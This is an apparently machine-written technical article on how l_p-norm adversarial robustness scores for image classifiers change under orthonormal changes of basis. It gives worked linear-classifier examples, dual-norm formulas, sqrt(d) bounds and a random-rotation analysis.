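# How adversarial robustness scores depend on the coordinate basis: l_p norms under orthonormal changes of representation

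## Norms, perturbation budgets and orthonormal changes of basis

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Researchers usually report it as the percentage of test inputs that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each one by a bounded amount. The bound needs a measure of size, and most measures in use depend on which numbers describe the input. A computer can store an image as a list of pixel values or as a list of the strengths of the cosine patterns that add up to the same image, and it can convert either list exactly into the other. Limiting the change to any one pixel allows different attacks than limiting the change to any one cosine pattern, so the same classifier can look robust under one limit and fragile under the other. Euclidean length is the exception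 because it is the same in every description of this sort.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) later coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for a flaw they had found in image classifiers. For an image x, they searched for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that made a network assign a chosen wrong label to x + r. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, they reduced the accuracy of a small two-hidden-layer network to zero with an average change of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1), which is a Euclidean length of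 about 1.6 over 784 pixels. Random noise about seventeen times larger left half of the digits correctly classified, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

A perturbation δ is the vector the attacker adds to the input x. The budget is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, normally all those with norm at most ε. An input's robust radius is the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every perturbation in the budget.

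The gap between ordinary and robust accuracy is still wide. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles figures from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the leaderboard's most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 75.28% when an attacker may change each colour value of every pixel by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

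The 75.28% is an upper estimate of robust accuracy. It counts the images on which a standard set of attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed on some of them. A certificate proves that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the decision on a given input, so counting the correctly classified images that have one gives a lower bound. Both kinds of figure are meaningful only for a particular norm, radius and set of coordinates, but papers tend not to state the coordinates because everyone assumes they are pixels.

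### Three norms and their duals

For a vector v with d coordinates and a number p of at least 1, the l_p norm is

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The l_1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the l_2 norm is ordinary length, and the l_∞ norm, the limit for large p, is the largest absolute value. The vector (3, −4) has l_1 norm 7, l_2 norm 5 and l_∞ norm 4. An l_∞ budget lets the attacker change every coordinate by up to the radius. With an l_1 budget of the same radius, the changes can add up to no more than the radius, so the attacker can use the full amount on one coordinate or spread it over many.

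Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for bounding the l_∞ norm. Digital images often store eight bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should not react to a change too small for the file format to record, and the l_∞ norm of a change is below that threshold exactly when every pixel entry is. This argument supports the pixel basis as much as the norm, since the rounding happens pixel by pixel. It does not cover a budget as large as 8/255, which is eight times the rounding step. Budgets of that size have to be justified on the grounds that people would not notice the change or would not care.

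The dual norm measures how much damage a budget can do to a linear score. Suppose a classifier computes w·x + b and decides by the sign. A perturbation moves the score by w·δ, and the largest possible move is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm. So l_1 and l_∞ are dual to each other, and l_2 is its own dual. Take w = (3, −4). Under an l_∞ budget the attacker pushes both coordinates by ε in the harmful direction and gains 7ε. Under an l_2 budget the best push runs along w and gains 5ε, and under an l_1 budget it all goes into the second coordinate and gains 4ε. Dividing the score by the dual norm gives the robust radius of a linear classifier, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes as

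$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used the l_∞ case to explain why high dimension helps the attacker. If the weights have average size m, the attacker's gain is εmd, which grows in proportion to the number of coordinates d while the l_∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% after they shifted every pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight.

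The same formula shows how the choice of basis can matter. Writing the input in new coordinates changes the coordinates of w too, and the l_1 norm of the new w can be much larger or smaller than that of the old one. The numerator, which is the score, stays the same.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

A neural network is not linear, so no formula delivers its worst perturbation and the attacker has to search. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, takes a small step that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the budget if it has left it, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the l_∞ version as

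$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y))\big),$$

where S is the budget, Π the projection back into it, α the step size, L the loss, y the true label and θ the model's parameters. For an l_∞ budget the projection just clips each coordinate of the perturbation to the interval from −ε to ε.

PGD can fail to find adversarial perturbations that exist. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is decent evidence that much worse perturbations are hard to reach by following gradients, but not proof that none exist. PGD can also take a lot of computation. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that a strong attack may need a limit of thousands of iterations to measure robustness accurately.

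Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the trainer perturbs the inputs within the budget so as to raise the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those perturbed inputs:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

With this method, Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. The budget S is part of the training objective, so the choice of norm and basis for S determines which perturbations the network learns to resist.

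PGD takes signs and clips coordinate by coordinate, so the attack depends on the basis. If Q is the matrix that converts the input to another basis, the attacker can work in that basis by converting the gradient g to Qg, taking signs, and converting back, which makes the step αQᵀ sgn(Qg). The attacker then clips the coordinates of Qδ.

### Orthonormal matrices and the transforms in common use

The matrices in question are orthonormal: QᵀQ is the identity, so Qᵀ undoes Q and no information goes missing. They preserve length, as the lecture notes *Transformation groups* prove in one line:

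$$\|Qx\|_2^2 = x^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}Qx = x^{\mathsf T}x = \|x\|_2^2.$$

An orthonormal change of basis Q preserves lengths and angles. The budget in basis Q is the set of perturbations δ for which the l_p norm of Qδ is at most ε. For p = 2 this set is the same for every Q, so l_2 robust accuracy does not depend on which orthonormal basis is used.

Three transforms supply most of the examples. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes a signal by the strengths of cosine patterns of increasing frequency. For d samples x₀, …, x_{d−1}, its coordinate number k is

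$$c_k\sum_{n=0}^{d-1} x_n\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi k(2n+1)}{2d}\Big),\qquad c_0=\sqrt{1/d},\quad c_k=\sqrt{2/d}\ \text{ for } k\ge 1.$$

For an image, one applies the discrete cosine transform along the rows and then along the columns. Photographs tend to be sparse in this basis, with a few large coefficients and many near zero, and JPEG compression exploits this sparsity.

The Fourier transform represents a vector as a sum of complex waves, so each coefficient has a magnitude and a phase. It preserves length when scaled by 1/√d. A Fourier-l_∞ budget bounds the largest magnitude among the perturbation's coefficients. The Hadamard transform uses patterns of plus and minus signs instead of waves. Every entry of its matrix is 1/√d or −1/√d, and the usual construction needs d to be a power of two.

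An orthonormal change of basis can stretch or shrink an l_∞ norm by a factor of at most √d, where d is the number of coordinates. One colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, so the maximum factor is 32. Brightening every pixel by 8/255 changes only the coefficient of the flat pattern in the DCT basis, by 32 × 8/255, or almost exactly 1. Turning a single pixel from black to white, a change of 1, moves each of the 1,024 Hadamard coefficients by 1/32, or 0.03125, just under 8/255. An l_∞ budget of 8/255 on Hadamard coefficients therefore lets an attacker turn a black pixel white, while the same budget on pixels limits the change to 8/255.

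### Which changes of basis preserve the other norms

The only orthonormal changes of basis that preserve the l_p norm for some p other than 2 are signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and may flip their signs. Suppose Q is orthonormal and preserves such a norm. Applying Q to the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere gives column i of Q. The squares of that column's entries add up to 1 because Q preserves length. For finite p, the p-th powers of their absolute values must also add up to 1. If a number is strictly between 0 and 1, its p-th power is smaller than its square when p is greater than 2 and larger when p is less than 2. The two sums can therefore agree only if every entry is 0, 1 or −1, so exactly one entry is nonzero. For p = ∞, the largest entry must have absolute value 1, and the others must be 0 because the squares add up to 1. Since the columns are orthogonal,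 no two have their nonzero entry in the same row, so Q is a signed permutation.

Johnston (2010), in *Isometries of the Vector p-Norms*, states the stronger fact that the conclusion holds for every square matrix that preserves such a norm, orthonormal or not. He works through p = 1 and p = ∞ and cites published proofs for the other values. Even when p is close but not equal to 2, the only rotations that preserve the norm are those that permute coordinates and flip signs.

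The failure is visible in two dimensions. The l_∞ budget of radius 1 is the square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Rotating it by 45 degrees puts the corners on the axes at distance √2 from the centre, which gives the diamond |δ₁| + |δ₂| ≤ √2, the l_1 budget of radius √2. The new coordinates are the scaled sum and difference of the old ones, (δ₁ + δ₂)/√2 and (δ₁ − δ₂)/√2. Strictly, this change of coordinates is a rotation plus a mirror flip, but the flip changes no l_p norm. For d = 2, the DCT, Fourier and Hadamard transforms all reduce to this sum-and-difference matrix.

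| Perturbation | In the new coordinates | l_1 norm, old and new | l_2 norm, old and new | l_∞ norm, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 2 and 1.41 | 1.41 and 1.41 | 1 and 1.41 |
| (1.2, 0) | (0.85, 0.85) | 1.2 and 1.70 | 1.2 and 1.2 | 1.2 and 0.85 |

With an l_∞ bound of 1 on the old coordinates, the attacker may use the perturbation (1, 1) but not (1.2, 0). With the same bound on the new coordinates, the attacker may use (1.2, 0) but not (1, 1). Neither budget contains the other, so neither test is stricter overall, and a classifier whose weak direction lies along an axis will fare differently from one whose weak direction lies along a diagonal.

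Rotation can turn the l_∞ square into the l_1 diamond only because they are two-dimensional. In three dimensions, the l_∞ shape is a cube with eight corners and the l_1 shape is an octahedron with six, so no rotation takes one to the other. In three or more dimensions, a rotated l_∞ budget is usually not an l_p budget for any p in the original coordinates.

### Turning a picture is something else

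The word "rotation" can be confusing here, because turning a square picture by 90 degrees only permutes its pixel values and so preserves every l_p norm. *Invariance vs. Robustness of Neural Networks* (Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam, 2020) uses this fact for the half turn, which swaps each pixel with the one opposite it across the centre. If a classifier gives every picture the same label before and after such a turn, then any perturbation that fools it on the original picture has a turned copy with the same l_p norm that fools it on the turned picture. Attack success rates on the original and turned pictures must therefore be identical.

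The rotations that change robustness scores act on a space with one axis for each colour channel of each pixel, or 3,072 axes for a CIFAR-10 image. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of many old ones, so displaying the new coordinates as pixels generally produces an unrecognisable image.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or translation can move an image far from the original in l_p norm, although a person barely sees the difference. This suggests that no l_p norm matches human perception. But it concerns the distance between an image and its transformed copy, so it doesn't affect the fact that permuting a vector's coordinates preserves its l_p norm.

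### Relabelling, moving the budget, retraining

People use "changing the representation" for three operations with quite different effects on a robustness score.

Relabelling changes the coordinates of the inputs, the classifier and the perturbations together. Let z = Qx be the new coordinates. The classifier f becomes the classifier that takes z and returns f(Qᵀz), and each perturbation δ becomes Qδ. Exactly the same attacks succeed, now written in the new coordinates, so every score is unchanged for every norm. The perturbation budget keeps its shape but is turned by Q. In the plane example it becomes a diamond, whereas "l_∞ norm at most 1" in the new coordinates defines a square, so imposing that constraint changes the budget and is no longer relabelling.

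Moving the budget means keeping the trained classifier and imposing the bound on Qδ instead of δ. The set of allowed attacks changes unless p = 2 or Q is a signed permutation, and scores can go up or down. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, argue that such budgets deserve attention because an attacker with full access to an image has no reason to work only in the pixel basis. They show CIFAR-10 images with imperceptible changes made in the DCT basis that far exceed 0.03, the pixel l_∞ bound that researchers generally accept as invisible. To implement these attacks, they place a fixed DCT layer followed by a fixed inverse DCT layer in front of an ordinary image network, and the attacker perturbs the values between the two. With no perturbation, the layers cancel and the network's output is unchanged.

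Adversarial training can also use such a budget. The network then learns different parameters, but it still receives pixels as input, and the bound is the only change to the training setup.

Retraining runs the learning algorithm on Qx instead of x and produces a new classifier. This classifier is guaranteed to be the old one written in the new coordinates only if the learner is rotation-equivariant. Otherwise the decision boundary can move, and then even an l_2 score can change. For example, a convolutional network detects patterns among neighbouring pixels, but after a rotation that mixes all pixels, adjacent coordinates no longer correspond to adjacent places in the image.

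Most of the known basis effects come from changing the basis in which the perturbation budget is defined. Examples include a linear classifier under a rotated l_∞ bound, random rotations of the bound, attacks on cosine and Fourier coefficients, and certificates restated in another basis. Asking how a leaderboard score in pixel coordinates would look in other coordinates also involves changing the budget's basis. Experiments that rotate the training data and rerun the learning algorithm concern retraining, and the geometry of the l_∞ and l_1 balls does not predict their results.

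Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activated single hidden units with those that most activated random combinations of units. They found the two sets about equally coherent in meaning, which suggests that a hidden layer's own axes need not be special. If the neighbouring weights can absorb a rotation of the activations without changing the output, the rotated model is the same function in different coordinates. However, an l_∞ bound on the rotated activations still allows a different set of perturbations from the same bound on the original ones.

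## A linear classifier whose robustness ranking reverses under a rotation

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact effect of measuring the perturbation budget in another basis. Four input coordinates are enough to build two classifiers, A and B, whose ranking by l_∞ robust radius reverses between two particular bases. The formula also shows how large such effects can get, and part of the reasoning also applies to neural networks.

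### The robust radius in basis Q

The robust radius of a linear classifier with score s = w·x + b is |s|/‖w‖_q, and half of the proof is Hölder's inequality, by which a perturbation δ moves the score by at most ‖δ‖_p‖w‖_q. Every perturbation with norm below |s|/‖w‖_q therefore leaves the decision unchanged. It remains to find a perturbation of exactly that norm that brings the score to zero, and Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, write one down for every p. For p = ∞ it is

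$$\delta=-\frac{s}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sgn}(w),$$

which moves every coordinate with a nonzero weight by the same amount. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the change to coordinate i is proportional to |w_i| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). All of these perturbations put the input exactly on the decision boundary, and the attacker needs slightly more to cross it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) simply doubles the l_∞ perturbation, which (for b = 0) turns a score of s into −s.

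*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the same result geometrically. The robust radius is the radius at which an l_p ball growing around x first touches the plane where the score is zero. For l_∞ the ball is a cube. Moving the budget to another basis rotates the cube but not the plane, so the cube generally touches the plane at a different size.

The algebra for basis Q takes one step. Since Q preserves inner products, w·δ equals (Qw)·(Qδ). The attacker now chooses the vector Qδ, with l_p norm at most ε, against the weights Qw. The robust radius in basis Q is therefore

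$$\rho_Q(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|Qw\|_q}.$$

Only the denominator depends on the basis, and only when p ≠ 2. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) makes the same substitution for the Fourier transform, with complex inner products.

The denominator is also the same for every input. Risse and colleagues plot robust error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some perturbation within the budget, against the budget. They prove that for a linear classifier, a change of norm only stretches the horizontal axis of this curve, by a ratio of dual norms. Their argument also works for a change of basis, with the stretch factor ‖Qw‖_q/‖w‖_q. So for any one two-class linear classifier, the inputs keep the same order from least to most robust in every basis.

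With more than two classes, that order can change. A linear classifier has one weight vector per class, and the attacker succeeds when any rival class outscores the predicted one. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, give the condition for l_∞ and l_2 budgets. Under that condition, the radius in basis Q is the minimum, over all rivals k, of the gap between the two scores divided by ‖Q(w_c − w_k)‖_q, where c is the predicted class. Each rival has its own denominator, so a new basis can change which rival is nearest.

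### Two classifiers in four dimensions

Take inputs with four coordinates and, as the new basis, the normalised Hadamard matrix

$$H=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Classifier A has weights (1, 0, 0, 0), so its score is the first coordinate. Classifier B has weights (½, ½, ½, ½), so its score is half the sum of all four. Both have b = 0. At the input x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1), A's score is 0.3 and B's is 0.4. Multiplying by H swaps the two classifiers' weight vectors and leaves their scores unchanged.

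| Budget | Dual norm of A's weights, old and new basis | A's robust radius, old and new | Dual norm of B's weights, old and new basis | B's robust radius, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞ | 1 and 2 | 0.3 and 0.15 | 2 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.4 |
| l_2 | 1 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 1 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| l_1 | 1 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.4 |

With an l_∞ budget of 0.25 in the old coordinates, the attacker can't change A's decision, which would require lowering the first coordinate by more than 0.3. The attacker can change B's decision by lowering every coordinate by slightly more than 0.2.

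Suppose the same bound applies to the Hadamard coordinates instead. The input becomes Hx = (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0), and A's score is half the sum of these numbers. Lowering each of them by slightly more than 0.15 makes the score negative. In the old coordinates, this attack lowers only the first coordinate, by slightly more than 0.3, which the old bound ruled out. B's score is the first Hadamard coordinate, 0.4, and the attacker can't bring it to zero. On a test set of inputs with these scores, A would have a robust accuracy of 100% and B of 0% in the old basis, and the figures would swap in the new one, even though the classifiers and inputs are the same.

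Under an l_1 budget, the change of basis instead doubles A's radius, from 0.3 to 0.6, and halves B's, from 0.8 to 0.4. The effects reverse because concentrated weight reduces the radius under an l_1 budget, while spread-out weight reduces it under an l_∞ budget. The ranking also flips, with B ahead in the old basis and A ahead in the new one.

Changing the norm can reorder classifiers even if the basis stays fixed. In the old basis, A is more robust under l_∞, and B is more robust under l_2 and l_1. Risse and colleagues give a related example with a set of points. One of their two linear classifiers has the lower robust error at every l_∞ budget, but the other has the lower robust error for a range of l_2 budgets.

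The ranking can reverse only if the two classifiers' weight vectors point in different directions. If B's weights were a multiple of A's, every change of basis would multiply both dual norms by the same factor, and the ranking would stay the same.

### How far a change of basis can move the radius

A simple limit holds for every classifier, linear or not. Let S be the set of perturbations that change the decision on a given input. This set depends on the classifier and the input, and it stays the same whatever norm or basis one uses to measure its members. The l_2 radius is the smallest value of ‖δ‖₂ over S, and the l_∞ radius in basis Q is the smallest value of ‖Qδ‖_∞ over the same set. (Strictly, both are infima.)

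In any vector v with d coordinates, the largest square is at most the sum of the squares, which is at most d times the largest square. Taking roots gives

$$\|v\|_\infty\le\|v\|_2\le\sqrt d\,\|v\|_\infty.$$

Put v = Qδ, whose length equals that of δ, and take the smallest value over S. With r₂ for the l_2 radius and r_∞ for the l_∞ radius in basis Q, the result is

$$\frac{r_2}{\sqrt d}\;\le\; r_\infty\;\le\; r_2\qquad\text{in every orthonormal basis } Q.$$

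The argument still works if the attacker must also keep every pixel between black and white, because that rule only removes perturbations from S.

For other values of p, the same comparison of norms gives

$$\frac{r_2}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\le r_p\le r_2\ \ (p\ge 2),\qquad r_2\le r_p\le d^{\,1/p-1/2}\,r_2\ \ (p\le 2).$$

So the l_p radius in any basis is within a factor of d^|1/2 − 1/p| of the l_2 radius, and the l_p radii in two bases differ by at most that factor. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) proves a version of the lower bound for graph classifiers, using √d for every p above 2. That is correct, but a factor as large as √d is necessary only for p = ∞.

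A 32 × 32 colour image has d = 3,072 coordinates, and √d is about 55.4. If its l_2 radius is 0.5, its l_∞ radius is between 0.009 (about 2.3/255) and 0.5 in every orthonormal basis. For p = 4 the bounds differ by a factor of about 7.4 instead of 55.4, so the l_4 radius is between 0.067 and 0.5.

The limits also imply that if one classifier's l_2 radius is more than √d times another's, its l_∞ radius is larger in every basis. In the four-dimensional example, √d is 2 and the l_2 radii, 0.4 and 0.3, differ by a factor of only 1.33, so the limits allow a reversal. For colour images of CIFAR-10 size, the limits guarantee the ranking only when the l_2 radii differ by a factor of more than 55, a very large gap between two competing models.

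### Sparse and dense weights

A linear classifier's l_∞ radius in basis Q is |s|/‖Qw‖₁, and its l_2 radius is |s|/‖w‖₂. The two are equal when Qw has a single nonzero coordinate (the sparse extreme). The l_∞ radius is √d times smaller than the l_2 radius when all coordinates of Qw have the same absolute value (the dense extreme), and √k times smaller when k coordinates have the same absolute value and the rest are zero. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) defines dense and sparse in a way that allows unequal entries. When entries are of order 1, it calls a vector dense if its l_1 norm grows like d and its l_2 norm like √d, and k-sparse if the two norms grow like k and √k.

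For any vector of the same length as w, some orthonormal matrix maps w to it, so every linear classifier reaches both extremes, each in a suitable basis. An evaluator who chose the basis after seeing the weights could report any l_∞ radius between r₂/√d and r₂.

Suppose that one classifier of 32 × 32 greyscale images compares the average brightness with a threshold, another compares the brightness of a single pixel with a threshold, and both quantities are 0.1 away from their thresholds. With an l_∞ bound on pixels, both classifiers have a radius of 0.1. In the Hadamard basis, the average-brightness classifier depends on only one coefficient, that of the flat pattern. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 changes this coefficient by 3.2, so the classifier's radius is 3.2. The single-pixel classifier depends equally on all 1,024 coefficients, so its radius falls to 0.1/32, or about 0.003, which is smaller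 than the other classifier's by a factor of 1,024. The classifiers' l_2 radii are 3.2 and 0.1 in both bases.

Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that the attacker's gain grows in proportion to d, assuming that the average size of a weight stays fixed as the input gets larger. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that the usual random initialisation makes each weight shrink like 1/√d. The l_2 norm of w then stays roughly constant, and the gain from an l_∞ budget grows like √d rather than d.

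Steunou and colleagues use the formula to argue for sparse principal component analysis (PCA) as a defence. PCA summarises each image by its coordinates along a few directions in which the data vary most, and the sparse variant restricts each direction to a small set of pixels. If W is the matrix of directions and u the weights of a linear classifier on the summary, the classifier's weights on the pixels are Wᵀu, and its l_∞ radius is the score divided by ‖Wᵀu‖₁. They infer that sparser directions give larger radii. This does not quite follow, because their lemma only lowers an upper bound on the norm, and the scores also change with W. Their experiments do support the idea. With a small nonlinear network after the projection, accuracy under attack fell more slowly for sparse PCA than for ordinary PCA. But their l_∞ bound is on pixels, the coordinates in which they made the directions sparse.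 In a basis where the same directions are dense, the formula would give a sparse-PCA classifier a smaller l_∞ radius.

*The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) notes that typical bases are closer to the dense extreme, because a random rotation spreads almost any fixed weight vector over all coordinates.

### The most robust classifier depends on the basis

So far the classifiers were fixed. One can also ask which linear classifier is the most robust possible on a given training set, and the answer changes with the basis too. Faghri and colleagues restate a result from a 2009 book on robust optimization by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. Take training inputs x_i with labels y_i of 1 or −1, and assume that some linear classifier gets all of them right. The largest budget ε that a linear classifier can withstand on every training input is then the solution of

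$$\max_{w,b}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\big(w\cdot(x_i+\delta)+b\big)>0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } \|\delta\|<\varepsilon,$$

and the classifier that achieves it also solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|_*\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ge 1\ \text{ for all } i,$$

where ‖w‖_* is the dual of the norm that bounds the perturbations.

The proof starts with a fixed classifier that gets every training input right. Its radius at x_i is y_i(w·x_i + b)/‖w‖_*, so the largest budget it withstands at every input is the smallest of these radii. Multiplying w and b by the same positive constant changes neither the decisions nor the radii, so we can scale every candidate to make its smallest value of y_i(w·x_i + b) exactly 1. The budget it withstands is then 1/‖w‖_*, which is largest when the dual norm is smallest. Requiring the smallest value to be at least 1, rather than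 exactly 1, gives the same minimum norm, because scaling down w and b reduces the norm of any candidate whose smallest value exceeds 1.

For a budget in basis Q, the quantity to minimise is ‖Qw‖_q. With an l_2 budget, this quantity is the length of w in every basis, and the solution is the support vector machine. With an l_∞ budget, it is the l_1 norm of Qw, which tends to favour weights that are sparse in basis Q.

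In the four-dimensional example, the most robust linear classifier depends on the basis. Let the training set consist of x = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1) with label 1 and −x with label −1. By symmetry the best b is 0, so the task is to minimise the dual norm of w subject to w·x ≥ 1. With an l_∞ bound on the old coordinates, the dual norm is smallest when all the weight is on the largest coordinate of x, which is the first. This gives classifier A, up to scale, and a budget of 0.3. In Hadamard coordinates x becomes (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0), so all the weight goes on the first Hadamard coordinate. This gives classifier B and a budget of 0.4. Using A when the bound is on Hadamard coordinates cuts the guaranteed budget from 0.4 to 0.15. The best classifier for an l_2 budget has weights proportional to x and withstands perturbations up to length 0.42 in both bases.

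Adversarial training of a linear model has a similar preference. For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues solved the attacker's problem exactly, which leaves the trainer to minimise the average of

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big).$$

When the perturbation is bounded in basis Q, ‖Qw‖₁ replaces ‖w‖₁. This penalty shrinks on inputs that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin, unlike an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. Adversarial training at a fixed ε may not find the most robust classifier. Faghri and colleagues note that it minimises an average loss, so it may leave one training input misclassified if that raises confidence on the others.

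The equivalence concerns the training inputs, and the classifier with the smallest dual norm is not always the best on new ones. Tsilivis and colleagues compare upper bounds on a linear classifier's robust error on new data under l_∞ perturbations when training keeps either the l_1 or the l_2 norm of the weights small. They assume that some weight vector w* labels every input correctly with a margin. If w* is sparse, the l_1 bound is lower for larger perturbations, because the l_2 bound contains an extra term of size ε√d‖w*‖₂. If w* is dense and the inputs are sparse, the l_2 bound is lower, even though l_1 is the dual of l_∞. Whether w* and the inputs are sparse depends on the basis. A label that depends on one cosine pattern has a dense w* in pixels and a sparse one in the DCT basis, so the better norm to keep small can change when the l_∞ budget is defined in DCT coefficients instead of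 pixels.

### From linear classifiers to networks

A neural network has no single weight vector, but its loss is approximately linear close to an input. If g is the gradient of the loss L at x, then L(x + δ) is about L(x) + g·δ, and g takes the place of w. Goodfellow and colleagues based the fast gradient sign method on this approximation. The attack takes one step, ε sgn(g), instead of PGD's many. With a bound in basis Q, the step changes as it does for PGD, to εQᵀ sgn(Qg), and the loss rises by approximately ε‖Qg‖₁, or ε‖Qg‖_q for a general l_p budget. One can estimate a robust radius by dividing the gap between the scores of the predicted class and a rival by the dual norm of that gap's gradient.

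Unlike a linear classifier's gradient, a network's gradient varies from input to input. It can be sparse in basis Q at one photograph and dense at another, so the same change of basis can raise the l_∞ radius of the first and lower that of the second. The change of basis can therefore change the order of a network's inputs by robustness, and robust accuracy averages over effects that may partly cancel.

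There is good evidence that the linear approximation explains much of a network's vulnerability. Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack misled a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, on 89.4% of MNIST test digits at ε = 0.25. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and strengths of regularisation, then attacked them with PGD. The average size of a network's gradient almost determined how vulnerable it was, whichever regularisation method they used. Their attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. A linear approximation is more accurate over such short distances, so the result is weaker evidence about perturbations of the usual size.

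In the same experiment, the average l_1 norm of the gradient was almost exactly proportional to the average l_2 norm across the trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that the pixel coordinates of the gradient behave like uncorrelated random numbers of equal variance. Rotating such a vector leaves its coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, so if this description were complete, a change of basis would have little effect on the l_∞ robustness of these networks. But the proportionality only involves norms in the pixel basis. Gradients concentrated on a few cosine patterns could also show it, and changing to the DCT basis would then make a large difference.

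The approximation can fail because the budget is too large. In any basis where no coordinate of the gradient is zero, a sign step changes every coordinate by ε, so its Euclidean length is ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that length is 1.74. The loss may curve considerably over that distance, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order terms can then dominate. PGD partly deals with this by recomputing the gradient after each short step.

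Another failure, known as gradient masking, occurs when the gradient is almost zero at the input and the loss rises steeply a little further away. Faghri and colleagues extend the dual-norm result to networks that are exactly linear around each training input, with the gradient in place of w, and name masking as the way in which the extension breaks down in practice. A tiny network on the four-dimensional inputs is enough to show it. Let its score be

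$$0.3-10\,\max(0,\;x_1-0.05),$$

and let the input be zero. The gradient there is zero, so the first-order formula gives an infinite radius in every basis. In fact the decision changes as soon as x₁ passes 0.08. The l_∞ radius is 0.08 in the original coordinates and 0.04 in Hadamard coordinates, where the attacker can push on all four at once. The gradient at the input reveals neither number, nor the factor of two between them. The √d limits still hold for this network, because their proof makes no use of gradients.

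## What a random rotation does

The √d limits describe the best and worst bases for a given classifier, and finding either requires knowing its weights. But in high dimensions, nearly every basis chosen without knowing the weights changes the l_∞ radius of a given linear classifier by almost the same factor. That factor depends on how sparse or dense the weights were in pixels.

### The l_1 norm of a randomly rotated vector

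Let Q be a random rotation, drawn uniformly from all d × d orthonormal matrices, and let w be a fixed nonzero weight vector. The vector Qw has the same length as w, and its direction is uniformly random. A vector g of d independent standard Gaussian numbers also has a uniformly random direction, so Qw/‖w‖₂ has the same distribution as g/‖g‖₂.

For large d the length of g is close to √d, because the average of the squares g_i² is close to 1. Each coordinate of Qw therefore behaves like a Gaussian number with standard deviation ‖w‖₂/√d. The average absolute value of a standard Gaussian number is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and adding up d coordinates gives

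$$\|Qw\|_1\;\approx\; d\cdot\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\|w\|_2}{\sqrt d}\;=\;\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}\;\|w\|_2 .$$
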